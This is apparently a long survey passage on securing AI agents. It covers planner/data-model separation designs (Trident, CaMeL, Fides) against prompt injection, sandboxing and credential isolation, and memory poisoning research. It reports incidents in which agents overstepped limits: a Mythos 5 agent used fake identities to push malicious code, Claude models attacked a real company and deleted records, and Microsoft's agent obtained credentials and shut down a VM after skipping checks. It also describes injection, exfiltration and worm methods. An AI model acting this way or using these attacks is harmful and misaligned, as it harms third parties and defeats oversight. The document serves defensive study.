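*Trident* (November 2026) describes an agent with three models. The planner chooses actions but never reads untrusted text. The data model reads that text, but has no tools and starts each query with an empty memory. The policy model writes the rules for the task from the user's request, the list of tools and the administrator's fixed rules, and finishes before any model reads untrusted data. A monitor made of ordinary code checks everything the three models produce.

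The planner can request two kinds of answer from the data model. If an answer has a fixed range, such as a yes or no or a choice from a list, the monitor shows it to the planner and deducts log₂ n bits from an influence budget, β, where n is the number of possible values. The monitor seals any other answer, such as a name or a sum of money, and gives the planner only a handle, which works like Fides's variables. A reply that an action succeeded or failed can also reveal something about hidden data, so it may use one bit of a feedback budget, σ.

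If everything the attacker doesn't control stays the same, including the models' random choices and the user's decisions, then all possible attacks together can produce at most

2^(β+σ)

different sequences of visible behaviour. With both budgets at zero there is only one sequence, so untrusted data can't affect the plan at all. The Trident team proved this and checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Fides can take account of the size of one answer, but keeps no total.

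The bound is loose in practice. The median run on the team's own benchmark used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback. Even 24 bits in total allow almost 17 million sequences, some of which could be harmful. The team set the budgets too high to affect the main tests, and attributes the results to the sealed text, the policies and the user's review of unusual actions.

These policies can refer to earlier calls, so they can stop a series of payments that are each small enough to pass alone. The administrator's rules always apply. Within them, the policy model sets a ceiling for the task and selects templates, such as one that allows a single payment of at most 5,000 to an account on an approved supplier's record. The monitor fills in the account later, when the planner looks up the supplier. If a call breaks the task's rules but not the administrator's, the monitor may prompt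 the user to approve it.

Sealing kept the attackers' text from the planner. Injections in the team's benchmark were typically 428 characters long, and the undefended planner received a median of 376 to 400 of those characters. No Trident planner received a fragment longer than 46 characters, and the longer of these fragments all matched wording that also occurred in runs without an attack or in the planner's own proposals. In a test with a coordinator and several specialist agents, injected text reached the coordinator in 17 of 90 attacked runs without a defence. With Trident, the coordinator received matching text in one attacked run, and that text was booking dates from the user's own request.

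### One malicious invoice under two designs

Suppose Ana tells the office agent to pay the invoice Northgate Paper just emailed and let Ben know. An attacker has broken into Northgate's mailbox and added two lines to a genuine invoice for 1,400. One gives a new bank account, and the other requests a copy of the payroll file. An ordinary planner would read both lines together with Ana's request and might act on them. The components in CaMeL and Trident receive the following.

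| | CaMeL | Trident |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, before any model reads the email | Ana's request and the list of tools | Ana's request and the list of tools |
| Policy model | none; people write the policies | Ana's request, the list of tools and the firm's fixed rules |
| Model that reads the email | the whole email, with both planted lines | the whole email, with both planted lines |
| Planner, afterwards | nothing | "invoice: yes", "supplier: Northgate", a handle for the amount, and Northgate's record |
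| Program that checks the payment | the attacker's account, with a tag showing that it came from the email | the account on Northgate's record, and an untrusted amount |
| Result | no payment | payment of 1,400 to Northgate's usual account |

The request for the payroll file fails in both designs. CaMeL's program has no step that sends a file, and the quarantined model can't add one. The request never reaches Trident's planner.

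In CaMeL, the attacker's bank account gets as far as an attempted payment. The program uses the quarantined model to extract the account from the email, then tries to pay it. If the firm's policy requires a payee from its own records, the interpreter blocks the payment. The planner could have written a better program that took the account from the firm's records and only the amount from the email. That program would pay Northgate if the policy accepts an amount from an untrusted source, but the planner has to write it before seeing any data.

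Trident's policy model has already selected the payment template. If the firm has eight approved suppliers, the two answers about the email total 1 + log₂ 8 = 4 bits. The planner looks up Northgate's record, and the monitor allows one payment to the account listed in it. If the planner tries to pay the account in the email instead, the monitor blocks the payment and reports only a failure.

Ana's request was unusually precise. If she had asked the agent to handle whatever Northgate's email required, CaMeL's planner could not have determined which program to write without reading the email.

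### Tasks that depend on what the email asks for

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls would complete it whatever the data contain, and data-dependent otherwise. Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are data-dependent, so a planner that fixes its tool calls in advance can do fairly well on that benchmark. The Trident team therefore built ReplanInject, in which 43 of 45 tasks require a plan that depends partly on untrusted content, and that content contains the attack.

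The team ran several designs on both benchmarks, including Progent. Progent's planner reads everything, while a model writes rules for the planner's actions and updates them as tool results arrive. The figures below are for attacked runs with GPT-4.1 and assume a careless user who approves every request.

| Design | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeding | ReplanInject: tasks completed | ReplanInject: attacks succeeding |
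|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.9% | 34.1% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 46.4% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| Fides, no approvals | 26.8% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| Fides, with approvals | 46.0% | 3.1% | 36.6% | 6.5% |
| Progent | 64.0% | 4.6% | 35.4% | 33.1% |
| Trident | 64.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% | 4.1% |

When nobody attacked, the undefended agent completed 82.5% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 68.0% for Trident, 42.3% for CaMeL and 25.8% for Fides without approvals.

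CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 116 of its 1,215 ReplanInject runs, including those without an attack. In 574 runs, its policy denied a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed.

The comparison somewhat favours Trident, because its designers also built ReplanInject, and most ReplanInject tasks need the kind of replanning that they designed Trident to allow. The CaMeL runs used policies that CaMeL's designers had written for AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Fides with approvals completed 75.2% of attacked ReplanInject runs, and Trident completed 64.4%. However, Fides asked the user more often, and in 90% of those runs its planner read free text derived from untrusted data, after which the user's review was the only remaining check.

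The choice of model also matters. The team avoided the newest models, whose developers train them to resist this type of attack. Even the undefended Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack on AgentDojo and completed 86.8% of its tasks, while CaMeL with the same model completed 50.8%. On that benchmark, restricting the planner lowered task completion and had no measurable benefit. But attacks on the undefended Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 12.9% of ReplanInject runs, and AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, so they don't test the model against an attacker who adapts.

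The Trident team tested adaptive attacks on its own system with GPT-4.1. The strongest raised the attack success rate from 4.1% to 10.0% when the user approved every request. Every successful attack involved a request that showed the user the attacker's action, so a perfectly attentive user would have stopped them all.

Trident had the most trouble with 18 tasks in which the content determines which actions to take and how many. It completed 22% to 41% of the attacked runs on these tasks, depending on the model. The team examined 48 failures. In 27, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool, and in 18, the data model answered wrongly or the planner stopped too early. Only one run failed because it needed text that Trident keeps sealed. However, the planner may have made some of its wrong choices because it had so little information.

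If a user says only "do what this email says", no design can reliably separate the user's wishes from the attacker's. On the three tasks of this kind, between 14% and 28% of attacks succeeded when the user approved everything.

### False values in a correct plan

An attacker can still falsify the data a plan uses, even when the planner is kept from reading the attacker's instructions. In the Northgate example, the attacker could leave the bank account alone and change the amount from 1,400 to 4,900. The plan would be the same, and a payment rule with a limit of 5,000 would allow the payment. No trusted record in Trident's version of this task contains the amount, so the monitor can only cap it. A firm that keeps purchase orders could check the invoice against the order, and this would work whatever the planner had read.

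Costa and colleagues give a milder example, in which an email makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. Their basic policy for comparing designs allows the agent to send that summary, because trusted input determined the choice of action and only the content is wrong. A stricter policy could also require trusted content, but then the agent could not send any summary of an outsider's email.

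Short answers can also be false. A bug report can point the repair agent to the wrong file, and Jacob and colleagues exclude such deception from their definition of prompt injection. In Trident, the attacker can make the data model name a different one of the eight approved suppliers, and a false answer uses the same three bits of the budget as a true one.

### When the model decides whether the rule applies

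In all these designs, software outside the models limits what the planner reads, what it does, or both. A simpler approach is to tell the model the rule and rely on it to comply. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested this in September with agents that hold one person's private records and receive messages from others. One defence was a strict instruction to check the sender's identity and ask the owner of the records for consent whenever someone requested information.

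The procedure was sound, but the model had to recognise when it was being asked for information. Shim and colleagues devised three attacks, none using prompt injection, that make disclosure look like ordinary shared work. These attacks extracted 43.8% to 75.6% of the private items, compared with 1.9% to 3.0% for the attacks the defence was developed to stop.

Shim and colleagues then built FlowSeal, which moves the decision out of the conversation. A program intercepts every attempt to write or share something. If the recipient is unknown and the agent has read protected records, a separate model compares the proposed text with those records and answers only "safe" or "blocked". This model can make mistakes, but it never sees the attacker's messages, and the agent can't skip the check. Leaks fell to between 0% and 3.3% across eight kinds of attack. When they switched off the interceptor but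 kept the instructions, leakage under one of the new attacks rose from 0.5% to 28.4%.

Agents with FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% for the best defence that relied on instructions. But when the owner was willing to share the records, agents with FlowSeal shared only 32.7% of the items, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences. This was mainly because they asked for consent less often.

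In the published Fides algorithm, code outside the model checks each call. This contradicts Shim and colleagues' untested suggestion that Fides has the same weakness because its model enforces the policy. Progent does have this weakness. Its rule-writing model reads tool results, so an injection can cause it to widen the rules. With a user who approved every update, between 7.0% and 41.8% of ReplanInject attacks on Progent succeeded, depending on the model. Trident's policy model avoids this because it receives neither tool results nor the planner's requests.

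### If the planner has an unintended goal

So far we have assumed that the planner is honest but could be misled by an outsider. Training might instead have given it a goal of its own, such as getting invoices paid as fast as possible even if the goods haven't arrived. Hiding the emails from the planner would not change that goal.

Some of the protection remains even if the planner pursues the wrong goal. Trident treats all three models as untrusted and proves that every call the agent executes complies with the administrator's rules. If the rules allow only payments of up to 5,000 to approved suppliers, the planner can't make any other payment, whatever its goal. The policies in CaMeL and Fides limit a planner in the same way. Trident's planner also can't persuade the policy model to grant wider permissions, because the policy model never receives its messages.

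A planner that sees less data also has fewer opportunities to misbehave. CaMeL's planner writes its program before it sees any data, so it can't exploit a particular kind of invoice unless it has written a condition for one in advance. A reviewer could look for such conditions before the program runs. *CaMeLoT* proposes checking CaMeL's plans in advance with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Such a check could find a program that pays before confirming delivery, if someone had written a rule requiring confirmation first.

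The guarantees about influence, however, lose most of their value. Trident's budgets limit how many different plans an attacker can cause, but they don't ensure that any of those plans is good. Even with both budgets at zero, the theorem would still hold for a planner that always pays too early.

Labels have the same limitation. To compare designs, Costa and colleagues use a basic policy that counts a tool call as safe if the model produced it from trusted inputs. This is a reasonable test for prompt injection, because an attacker who can't affect the inputs can't affect the call. But a call that passes the test is only safe if the model makes good decisions from trusted inputs.

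One AgentDojo task shows how that assumption can fail without any bad intent. The user asked the agent to change a password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The planner in Fides saw the transactions' dates and amounts, but not their descriptions, which were untrusted. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. Fides allowed this because only trusted data had influenced the decision. If the planner had read the description, its prompt would have become untrusted and the policy would have blocked the change. The policy therefore allowed the less informed decision, and a planner could exploit this by leaving data unread to keep an action permitted.

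Trident has a more direct gap. When a call exceeds the limits for a task but complies with the administrator's rules, the monitor normally asks the user. But if all the call's inputs are trusted, the monitor approves it without showing the user. Suppose the planner has already paid Northgate and proposes a second payment, with the account from Northgate's record and the amount from the firm's own purchase order. The task allowed only one payment, but no outsider has influenced this call. Unless the administrator's rules forbid it, the second payment goes through without Ana seeing it. The firm could have the monitor show Ana such calls too, but she would then have more requests to read.

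The separation between the models may also be weaker than it looks. In the Trident tests, the same underlying model served as the planner, the data model and the policy model, so a bad behavior learned in training could appear in all three at once. Jacob and colleagues restrict only what the quarantined model sends to the planner, not what the planner sends back. That makes sense if the danger comes from the emails, but it lets a planner with its own goal send anything to the model that reports on them.

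Approved payees and payment limits still constrain such a planner, and a count of payments that only a person can override would stop it from paying twice. These controls would still let it pay Northgate's genuine invoice before the paper had arrived, because every value in the payment would be correct even though the decision to pay was wrong.

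## Sandboxes and credentials that limit what tools can reach

A rule such as "pay only approved suppliers" is easy to enforce because the payment tool does only one thing. Many agents also have a tool that runs any program the model writes. The office agent might use it to extract figures from suppliers' PDF invoices. But a program that can open an invoice may also be able to open the payroll file, or upload both to a website. Each program reaches the monitor as a call to the same tool, and reading a program does not reliably reveal everything it will do. The firm can instead restrict the sandbox the program runs in.

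*Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) describes the traditional use of a sandbox as running software from unknown developers with little risk to the rest of the computer. In an agent, the unvetted software comes from the model.

### How a sandbox restricts a program

A program can open a file or a network connection only through the kernel, the core of the operating system. In the simplest kind of sandbox, process isolation, the kernel checks each request against a set of rules and refuses those that break them. A container also gives a group of programs its own view of the file system and network. However, these programs normally share a kernel with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in that kernel can let them escape the container.

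A virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor makes part of the real computer, the host, behave like a separate one. A program that takes over the VM's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host. This extra protection uses more memory and makes start-up slower.

The office agent could do little in a completely closed sandbox, so its designers have to open some channels. They can mount a folder from the host, which makes it appear inside the sandbox, perhaps as read-only. They can send all outgoing traffic through a proxy, a relay program that permits connections only to sites on an allowlist. Tools also need credentials, such as passwords and access tokens. The designers can store these inside the sandbox, or keep them outside and have the proxy add them to approved requests.

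Most of these measures reduce a program's ambient authority but don't remove it. If the PDF program runs under Ana's login without a sandbox, it can do anything Ana can do on that computer. Inside a sandbox it can do much less, but any other program in the sandbox has the same access, including one that an attacker's email caused the model to write.

| Measure | What it limits | Authority that remains |
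|---|---|---|
| Process isolation, container or VM | the files, networks and processes a program can reach | ambient authority over everything inside |
| Mounted folder | access to the host's files, and whether programs can change them | ambient authority over that folder |
| Network allowlist | the sites a program can contact | ambient authority to use whatever those sites offer |
| Password stored in the sandbox | nothing beyond the limits on the account | ambient authority over the account, for anyone who copies the password |
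| Token for one session | how long access lasts, and often its scope | a capability, usable for anything the session permits |
| Token for one operation | the action, its target and the number of uses | a capability for that operation only |

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) also distinguishes sandboxing, which determines whether an agent can reach a resource, from bounded authority, which determines what the agent may do there. In CoSAI's example, an agent's permissions specified which booking service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on.

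### Three Anthropic products

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that it isolates its three main agent products differently, depending on what each agent has to reach and how well its users can supervise it.

In claude.ai, the chat product, the model's programs run on Anthropic's servers in a container with gVisor, a layer that handles many of a program's requests before they reach the host's kernel. The file system lasts for one session. Programs in the container can't reach the user's own files, which protects those files from harmful programs but also prevents useful ones from working on them.

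Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the user's computer. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic reports that users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew, though the high approval rate could also mean that most requests were harmless. Anthropic then added process isolation, which let the agent write within the project folder and blocked the network by default. The number of prompts fell by 84%, but Anthropic gives no figure for how carefully users read the remaining ones.

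This sandbox still lets programs read files outside the project, possibly including stored passwords, so it depends heavily on the network block. In the exercise where an employee pasted a researcher's harmful prompt into Claude Code, the agent sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concludes that only blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have prevented this.

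Cowork, the third product, is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge a technical command. It runs programs in a VM on the user's computer and mounts a folder the user chooses there, along with the product's own settings folder. Users can make a folder read-only, allow changes, or allow changes but not deletions. The user's credentials stay on the host. The VM gets a single-session token with narrower permissions, which the user or firm can revoke without affecting the user's login.

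Cowork's whole agent originally ran inside a VM, and nothing outside the VM could grant it an exception. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it, so a tired user or a persuasive prompt injection can cause a command to run outside. However, Cowork stopped working whenever its VM failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent loop out of the VM and kept only the programs it runs inside. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the VM still controls those programs' access to files and the network.

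A sandbox also has to be in place before anything untrusted can act. Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Claude Code now processes the project's settings only after the user agrees.

### What an allowed site permits

Cowork's agent must contact Anthropic's servers to work, so the proxy's allowlist included them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make the agent upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because it checked only the destination.

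Anthropic now regards each entry on an allowlist as a "capability grant", because it permits every function the agent can reach through that site. In Hardy's terms, the entry leaves ambient authority in place because it names a site but not an account or an operation. Tymshare's compiler had similarly broad access, since it could write to every file in its directory. If the office agent's allowlist contains the bank's website, a program that can log in there might be able to add a payee or raise a limit as well as make a payment.

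Anthropic's fix brought the system closer to Hardy's design. A second proxy lets a request through only if it carries the session token issued to the VM, so an attacker's credentials no longer work even though the site is still allowed. This proxy runs inside the VM because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

An agent that gains full control of the VM may be able to interfere with controls that run inside it. Anthropic enforces two of the VM's six main isolation mechanisms from outside the VM's kernel, where they would survive such a takeover. It relies mainly on these two and keeps the other four simple.

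### The security software outside

Firms commonly install endpoint detection software on employees' computers to watch for suspicious programs and file changes. Security teams at companies evaluating Cowork found that this software could detect the hypervisor running but nothing inside the VM, because the boundary that kept the agent from reaching the host also blocked the host's monitor from observing the agent.

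Anthropic's partial remedy is to let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring. For example, a log may show that the office agent uploaded the payroll file last night, but too late for anyone to stop the upload. If software inside the VM writes the log, an agent that has taken over the VM could also falsify it.

A monitor at the boundary can recover some of this visibility. A proxy can inspect each outgoing request, and in Claude Code and Cowork, proxies can also inspect what a tool returns before the model reads it. The office firm could use a proxy to block an upload without looking inside the VM. It still would not know which program assembled the file or whether the agent had altered records in the mounted folder, because both can happen without an outside connection.

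Anthropic also moved local tool servers, the programs that connect Cowork to things like databases, out of the VM, partly because they were harder to audit there. They also tended to break when the VM changed, and some needed access to programs on the host. They now run like any other software the user installs, so the VM no longer limits what they can reach, and administrators decide which ones to allow.

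### Microsoft's operations agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. Many people in a company share it, and it has access to systems that customers depend on. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026) describes four failures, none involving an attacker, that led Microsoft to redesign the agent.

| What the agent did | Main restriction now | What could still go wrong |
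|---|---|---|
| Obtained a new GitHub credential itself after the old one expired | real credentials stay outside the VM | a permitted use of a credential may still be a mistake |
| Sent a test image to a public text-recognition service | the network is closed except to approved destinations | data can leave through an approved destination |
| Copied a customer's secret into its report and memory | a filter on tool results, which Microsoft is testing internally | the filter may not recognise a secret |
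| Shut down a VM after completing three of five safety checks | a person must approve every change | the person may approve a wrong change |

In the original design, the harness, the model's programs and the credentials were on the same machine, so the agent could read the code that was supposed to control it. Microsoft now runs the agent's reasoning and control software in a separate, trusted environment. Each agent's tools and programs run in a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly. The agent can install software and change files there, but the policies and the login system are outside the microVM.

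Credentials were harder to separate, because ordinary programs expect to log in. When a tool inside the microVM asks for a credential, it receives a placeholder. A proxy at the boundary checks that the request belongs to the current tool call and that its destination and operation are allowed. If the checks pass, the proxy replaces the placeholder with a short-lived credential. The placeholder works only once and only at this proxy, so a program gains nothing by copying it.

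This is close to the capability Hardy wanted for the compiler. Like a token for a single payment, it limits what the agent can do, but the planner can't use it to check whether the goods have arrived.

A shared agent could also become a confused deputy for its own users. A junior employee might ask it to change a system that only an administrator may change, or teach it something that affects an administrator's later session. Microsoft therefore sets the agent's tools, visible memory and credentials according to who is asking. The agent may have less authority than that person but never more. According to Microsoft's documentation, an administrator can lend the agent temporary permissions for a command. The action still fails if the administrator lacks the necessary rights, and the result shows who gave permission.

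The fourth failure is the hardest to prevent this way. The agent had permission to shut down the VM, but the logging service it needed for its remaining checks had stopped working. It remembered a similar case in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. For now, Microsoft lets the agent read without asking, requires approval for changes and blocks deletions. Mehta and Agarwal acknowledge that this leaves people operating the system "one click at a time", and Anthropic's experience suggests that they may stop reading the requests carefully. Microsoft is building a separate guard that scores each action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence is, so that low-risk changes can proceed without a person.

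Microsoft continues to find gaps. An action it had blocked through one tool was still possible through another route, which violates Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. After Microsoft had approved an outside tool server, the server could also expand what it offered without anyone noticing.

### When the sandbox itself breaks

A sandbox can fail because a program gets past its boundary, or it can work as configured and still allow too much. Better isolation software addresses the first problem, but the second requires changing what the sandbox permits.

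In May, Anthropic wrote that established isolation software had been dependable across its products and that the failures had come from components it built itself. By late summer, there was more reason to doubt the established software too. OpenAI had disclosed that its models used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed sandbox during an evaluation. In August, the security firm Trail of Bits tested whether GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, could escape an ordinary VM. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the firm's conclusion that such a VM can't hold a current agent that is good at hacking. Even a harmless-looking feature such as a display gives the agent more software to attack.

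These findings are compatible because Anthropic was describing mostly ordinary use, in which an agent seldom has a reason to attack the hypervisor, while Trail of Bits was testing an agent with strong hacking skills. A model taking a hacking test is much more likely to try to break out than the office agent is. *Guillotine*, a research proposal that Schneier (2025) describes in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, calls for hypervisors designed to isolate powerful models, partly because such a model might study the hypervisor or the hardware under it.

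A sandboxed agent can also cause harm through files that programs outside the sandbox later use. Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, describes research that Pillar Security published in July. A coding agent that never left its sandbox wrote a file in the project folder, and a trusted program outside later acted on it. The folder therefore let the agent influence a component with more authority. For the office agent, the equivalent would be a spreadsheet that it can edit and that another program uses to make payments.

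### When an intact sandbox allows too much

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a serious incident of this kind in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran hacking challenges 122 times with seven models. The agents ran in VMs isolated from AISI's other systems, but AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the model developers' filters against hacking, which is common in tests of what a model can do.

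In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not 19 independent failures. That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

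No agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. A stronger hypervisor would have made no difference, because the agents used a connection that AISI had granted. Willison (2026) was most surprised that the evaluation had no network restrictions. AISI already limited network access in its other evaluations. It now plans to do the same in its hacking tests and to require a justification for any internet access it grants.

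The activity began on 25 July. AISI had no monitor designed to detect it, and its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic only on 28 July. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI is now building monitoring that can block such actions during an evaluation.

In Anthropic's case, a configuration error gave Claude models internet access during evaluations built by an outside partner, although the prompts said they had none. The models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in four incidents, which together involved seven evaluation runs. In one incident, a model attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.

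Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the partner had isolated the environments as intended. This is plausible, because the models did not have to defeat any barrier, but the incidents do not show that a closed sandbox would have held against a model determined to escape. Anthropic does not attribute the incidents to configuration errors alone. It later found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real.

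The prompt's false statement that there was no internet access may have contributed to this, because it gave the model some reason to conclude that a website it could reach was part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore asks evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model it has no access. That instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open.

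The same document admits that Anthropic had relied largely on the environment's configuration as its only defence. Anthropic now wants hacking tests to run without internet access by default, connected only to the model's own service and with the access keys outside the sandbox. It also wants evaluators to check this setup before every evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution within the permitted limits, since an impossible task encourages the model to look for one outside them. In a review of recent evaluations run with its own sandbox software, Anthropic found no escapes to forbidden outside resources. It found several configuration errors that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems.

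### Green's assessment and the other views

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (September 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green describes two views on whether better sandboxes could stop agents from exceeding their permissions. Many security specialists think AI companies only need to isolate their agents competently. Many alignment researchers think a sufficiently capable agent will eventually find a way out, so its developers must ensure that its goals don't lead it to try.

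Green agrees with the security specialists that the companies have not given isolation a fair test. OpenAI's research environments had known weaknesses and, as far as Green can tell, no security team with clear authority to stop a training run. Failures under those conditions don't show that good isolation is impossible. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek had made a stronger version of this point in July, in a comment Willison quoted. He thought that even a freely available model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have escaped this way, and that the escape was surprising only to people who had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder.

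But Green doubts that good isolation would be enough. Useful agents need information, and the channels that bring it in can also carry instructions in or data out. Green compares this to a prison with perfect walls and an open gate. Someone has to inspect all the traffic through these channels, and agents produce far too much for people to read, so the companies would need another model to inspect it. To rely on that model, they would have to know how to build a trustworthy one, which is the problem they had hoped the sandbox would let them avoid.

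AISI's evaluation supports the first part of this argument, because the agents had internet access for a legitimate reason and misused it. The argument is weaker where it moves from human inspectors to a warden model. Mehta and Agarwal prefer fixed rules to a model's judgement wherever possible, and Microsoft's proxy can reject a credential for the wrong destination without understanding the agent's plans. The office firm could likewise check the payee and the amount against a purchase order. Such rules work best when an agent has a narrow job. An OpenAI security engineer quoted by Green describes research environments where a model may need hundreds of tools and thousands of researchers keep changing the set-up. Complete rules would be much harder to write for such environments, and even Microsoft wants its new guard to judge the evidence behind an action.

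Two weeks earlier, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) had also sought a middle position between the two camps. Anthropic combines the two positions, treating isolation as necessary but saying a model should still behave well when the isolation fails.

Green also worries about agents that follow instructions from the wrong person. Meta's personal agent, Muse, runs in a container, and its credentials and the components that approve its actions are kept outside. Green admires this design but still expects it to be hit eventually by a worm, a message that makes an agent carry out an instruction and pass the message on to other agents. The worm could spread even if each agent stayed in its sandbox and used only the email or chat access its owner had granted. OpenAI's agents had already influenced one another from separate sandboxes through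 a shared package server. Lemmer-Webber (2026) predicted such a worm in March in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, but Green had not seen one outside research by late September.

A worm that spreads through messages needs only an agent that follows instructions in the text it reads and can write to other agents, so neither a stronger VM nor better-hidden passwords would stop it. Limits on sending would help more. If an office agent can read suppliers' emails but can send only payments with fixed fields, it can't forward the worm. If it can also reply to suppliers in its own words, it could pass the worm to any supplier whose mail another agent reads.

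## What memory carries from one task to the next

A worm needs a message to get from one agent to another. Memory is another channel, which can carry text from an agent's earlier work to its later work. When several people or agents share a memory store, text can also pass between them.

Where an agent keeps text determines how long it lasts and whom it can reach. The prompt lasts only as long as the task. Notes kept between tasks last longer, and those in a shared store can also reach other users or agents. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) also count the environment the agent works on as a store. An agent that has no notes can still find what it left in a spreadsheet.

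Text can change as it moves between these places. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which software that condenses long prompts kept an average of 17% of the user's constraints. The office agent could lose Ana's instruction to ask her before paying any new account, but keep the account number from a supplier's email.

### How planted text outlives its task

Memory poisoning means getting false or malicious text into an agent's memory so that it affects later tasks. It works only if the agent stores the text, retrieves it during a later task and acts on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured these steps separately for six models. They planted false memories about the user in documents such as news articles and legal filings. The models that managed their own memory stored between 6.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 97% (GPT-5.4) of the false memories meant to change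 what an agent does with its tools.

The later steps depended mostly on the subject of the new task. Once the false memory was stored, the agent retrieved it for 94% to 98% of related requests and then acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases. It retrieved the memory for only 13% to 18% of unrelated requests. Across all steps, 3% to 66% of attacks succeeded on related agent tasks, depending on the model. Pulipaka and colleagues also took 25 attacks that had worked in their tests and tried them on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Each stored the false memory in 24 cases.

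Telling models not to save such text helped some much more than others. With an optimised warning, Kimi K2.6 stored 6.2% of false memories about behaviour and preferences, down from 95%, but an attack adapted to the warning raised the share to 64.6%.

The design of the memory also affects how often planted text comes back in later tasks. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted text in one tool result and followed it through sequences of up to 35 tasks with five memory systems. Four of the systems stored it in almost every run, but it came back in 90% of later tasks with A-MEM and in only 33% with Graphiti. Graphiti returns short facts about how things are related instead of the original notes, and in a run the researchers inspected, those facts omitted the planted text. The agent carried out the attacker's aim in 8% to 21% of later tasks, and in up to 46% after the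 researchers tuned the text to each system.

The planted text also multiplied. An agent that acts on a bad note may describe what it did in a new note, which repeats the old one. With the tuned text, 63% of the tasks in which A-MEM returned planted material involved such later copies, so deleting the first note would often not have been enough. Harmless conversations already in memory weakened the effect. With about 50 of them, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at most 5.3% of later tasks, but with the worst-affected system, 45% of the runs still included at least one such task.

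### When a summary drops its source

Agents usually store short notes that a model has condensed from their transcripts, and the condensing can remove the evidence that a claim came from a stranger. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page that contains an instruction to resume a certain workflow in future. The agent records this as "user workflow memory", so to a later planner it looks like the user's own habit.

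Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, used 350 pairs of histories to test how often an agent's notes give a claim more authority than its source allows. In one history of each pair, the user states a fact or preference. In the other, the same claim comes only from a source that can't authorise its later use, such as a third-party report. The researchers combined seven ways of writing notes with seven models, and 48 of the 49 combinations made this error with some claims. The remaining one avoided it by storing none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the error affected 17.8% of the unauthorised claims, and the notes omitted another 74%.

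Zhan and colleagues then gave agents notes without a source. The agents took the corresponding action in 50.3% of cases where the user had not authorised it and 49.4% of cases where the user had, so they evidently could not distinguish the two cases. Naming the source in the note's wording reduced the rate of unauthorised actions only to 40.5%. A correct authority label in a separate field reduced it to 5.8%, and the agents still completed 53.9% of the authorised actions.

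The labels also worked when software produced them. A model identified the message that supported each note, and a fixed rule assigned a label based on who sent that message. In a test of the whole process, unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, and completed tasks went from 139 to 140. But the labels still depended on the acting model following them, and GPT-5.4 mini took 33.1% of the unauthorised actions even when notes without a source had correct labels.

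### MemLineage

Lineage tracking records which earlier items contributed to each note, so that ordinary code can check those items before the agent acts on the note. Ouyang and Hou (2026) describe one such design in *Memlineage*.

1. Whoever writes an entry signs it cryptographically. The signature covers the text, a trust label and a list of the earlier entries that influenced it, called its parents. An append-only log records every entry.
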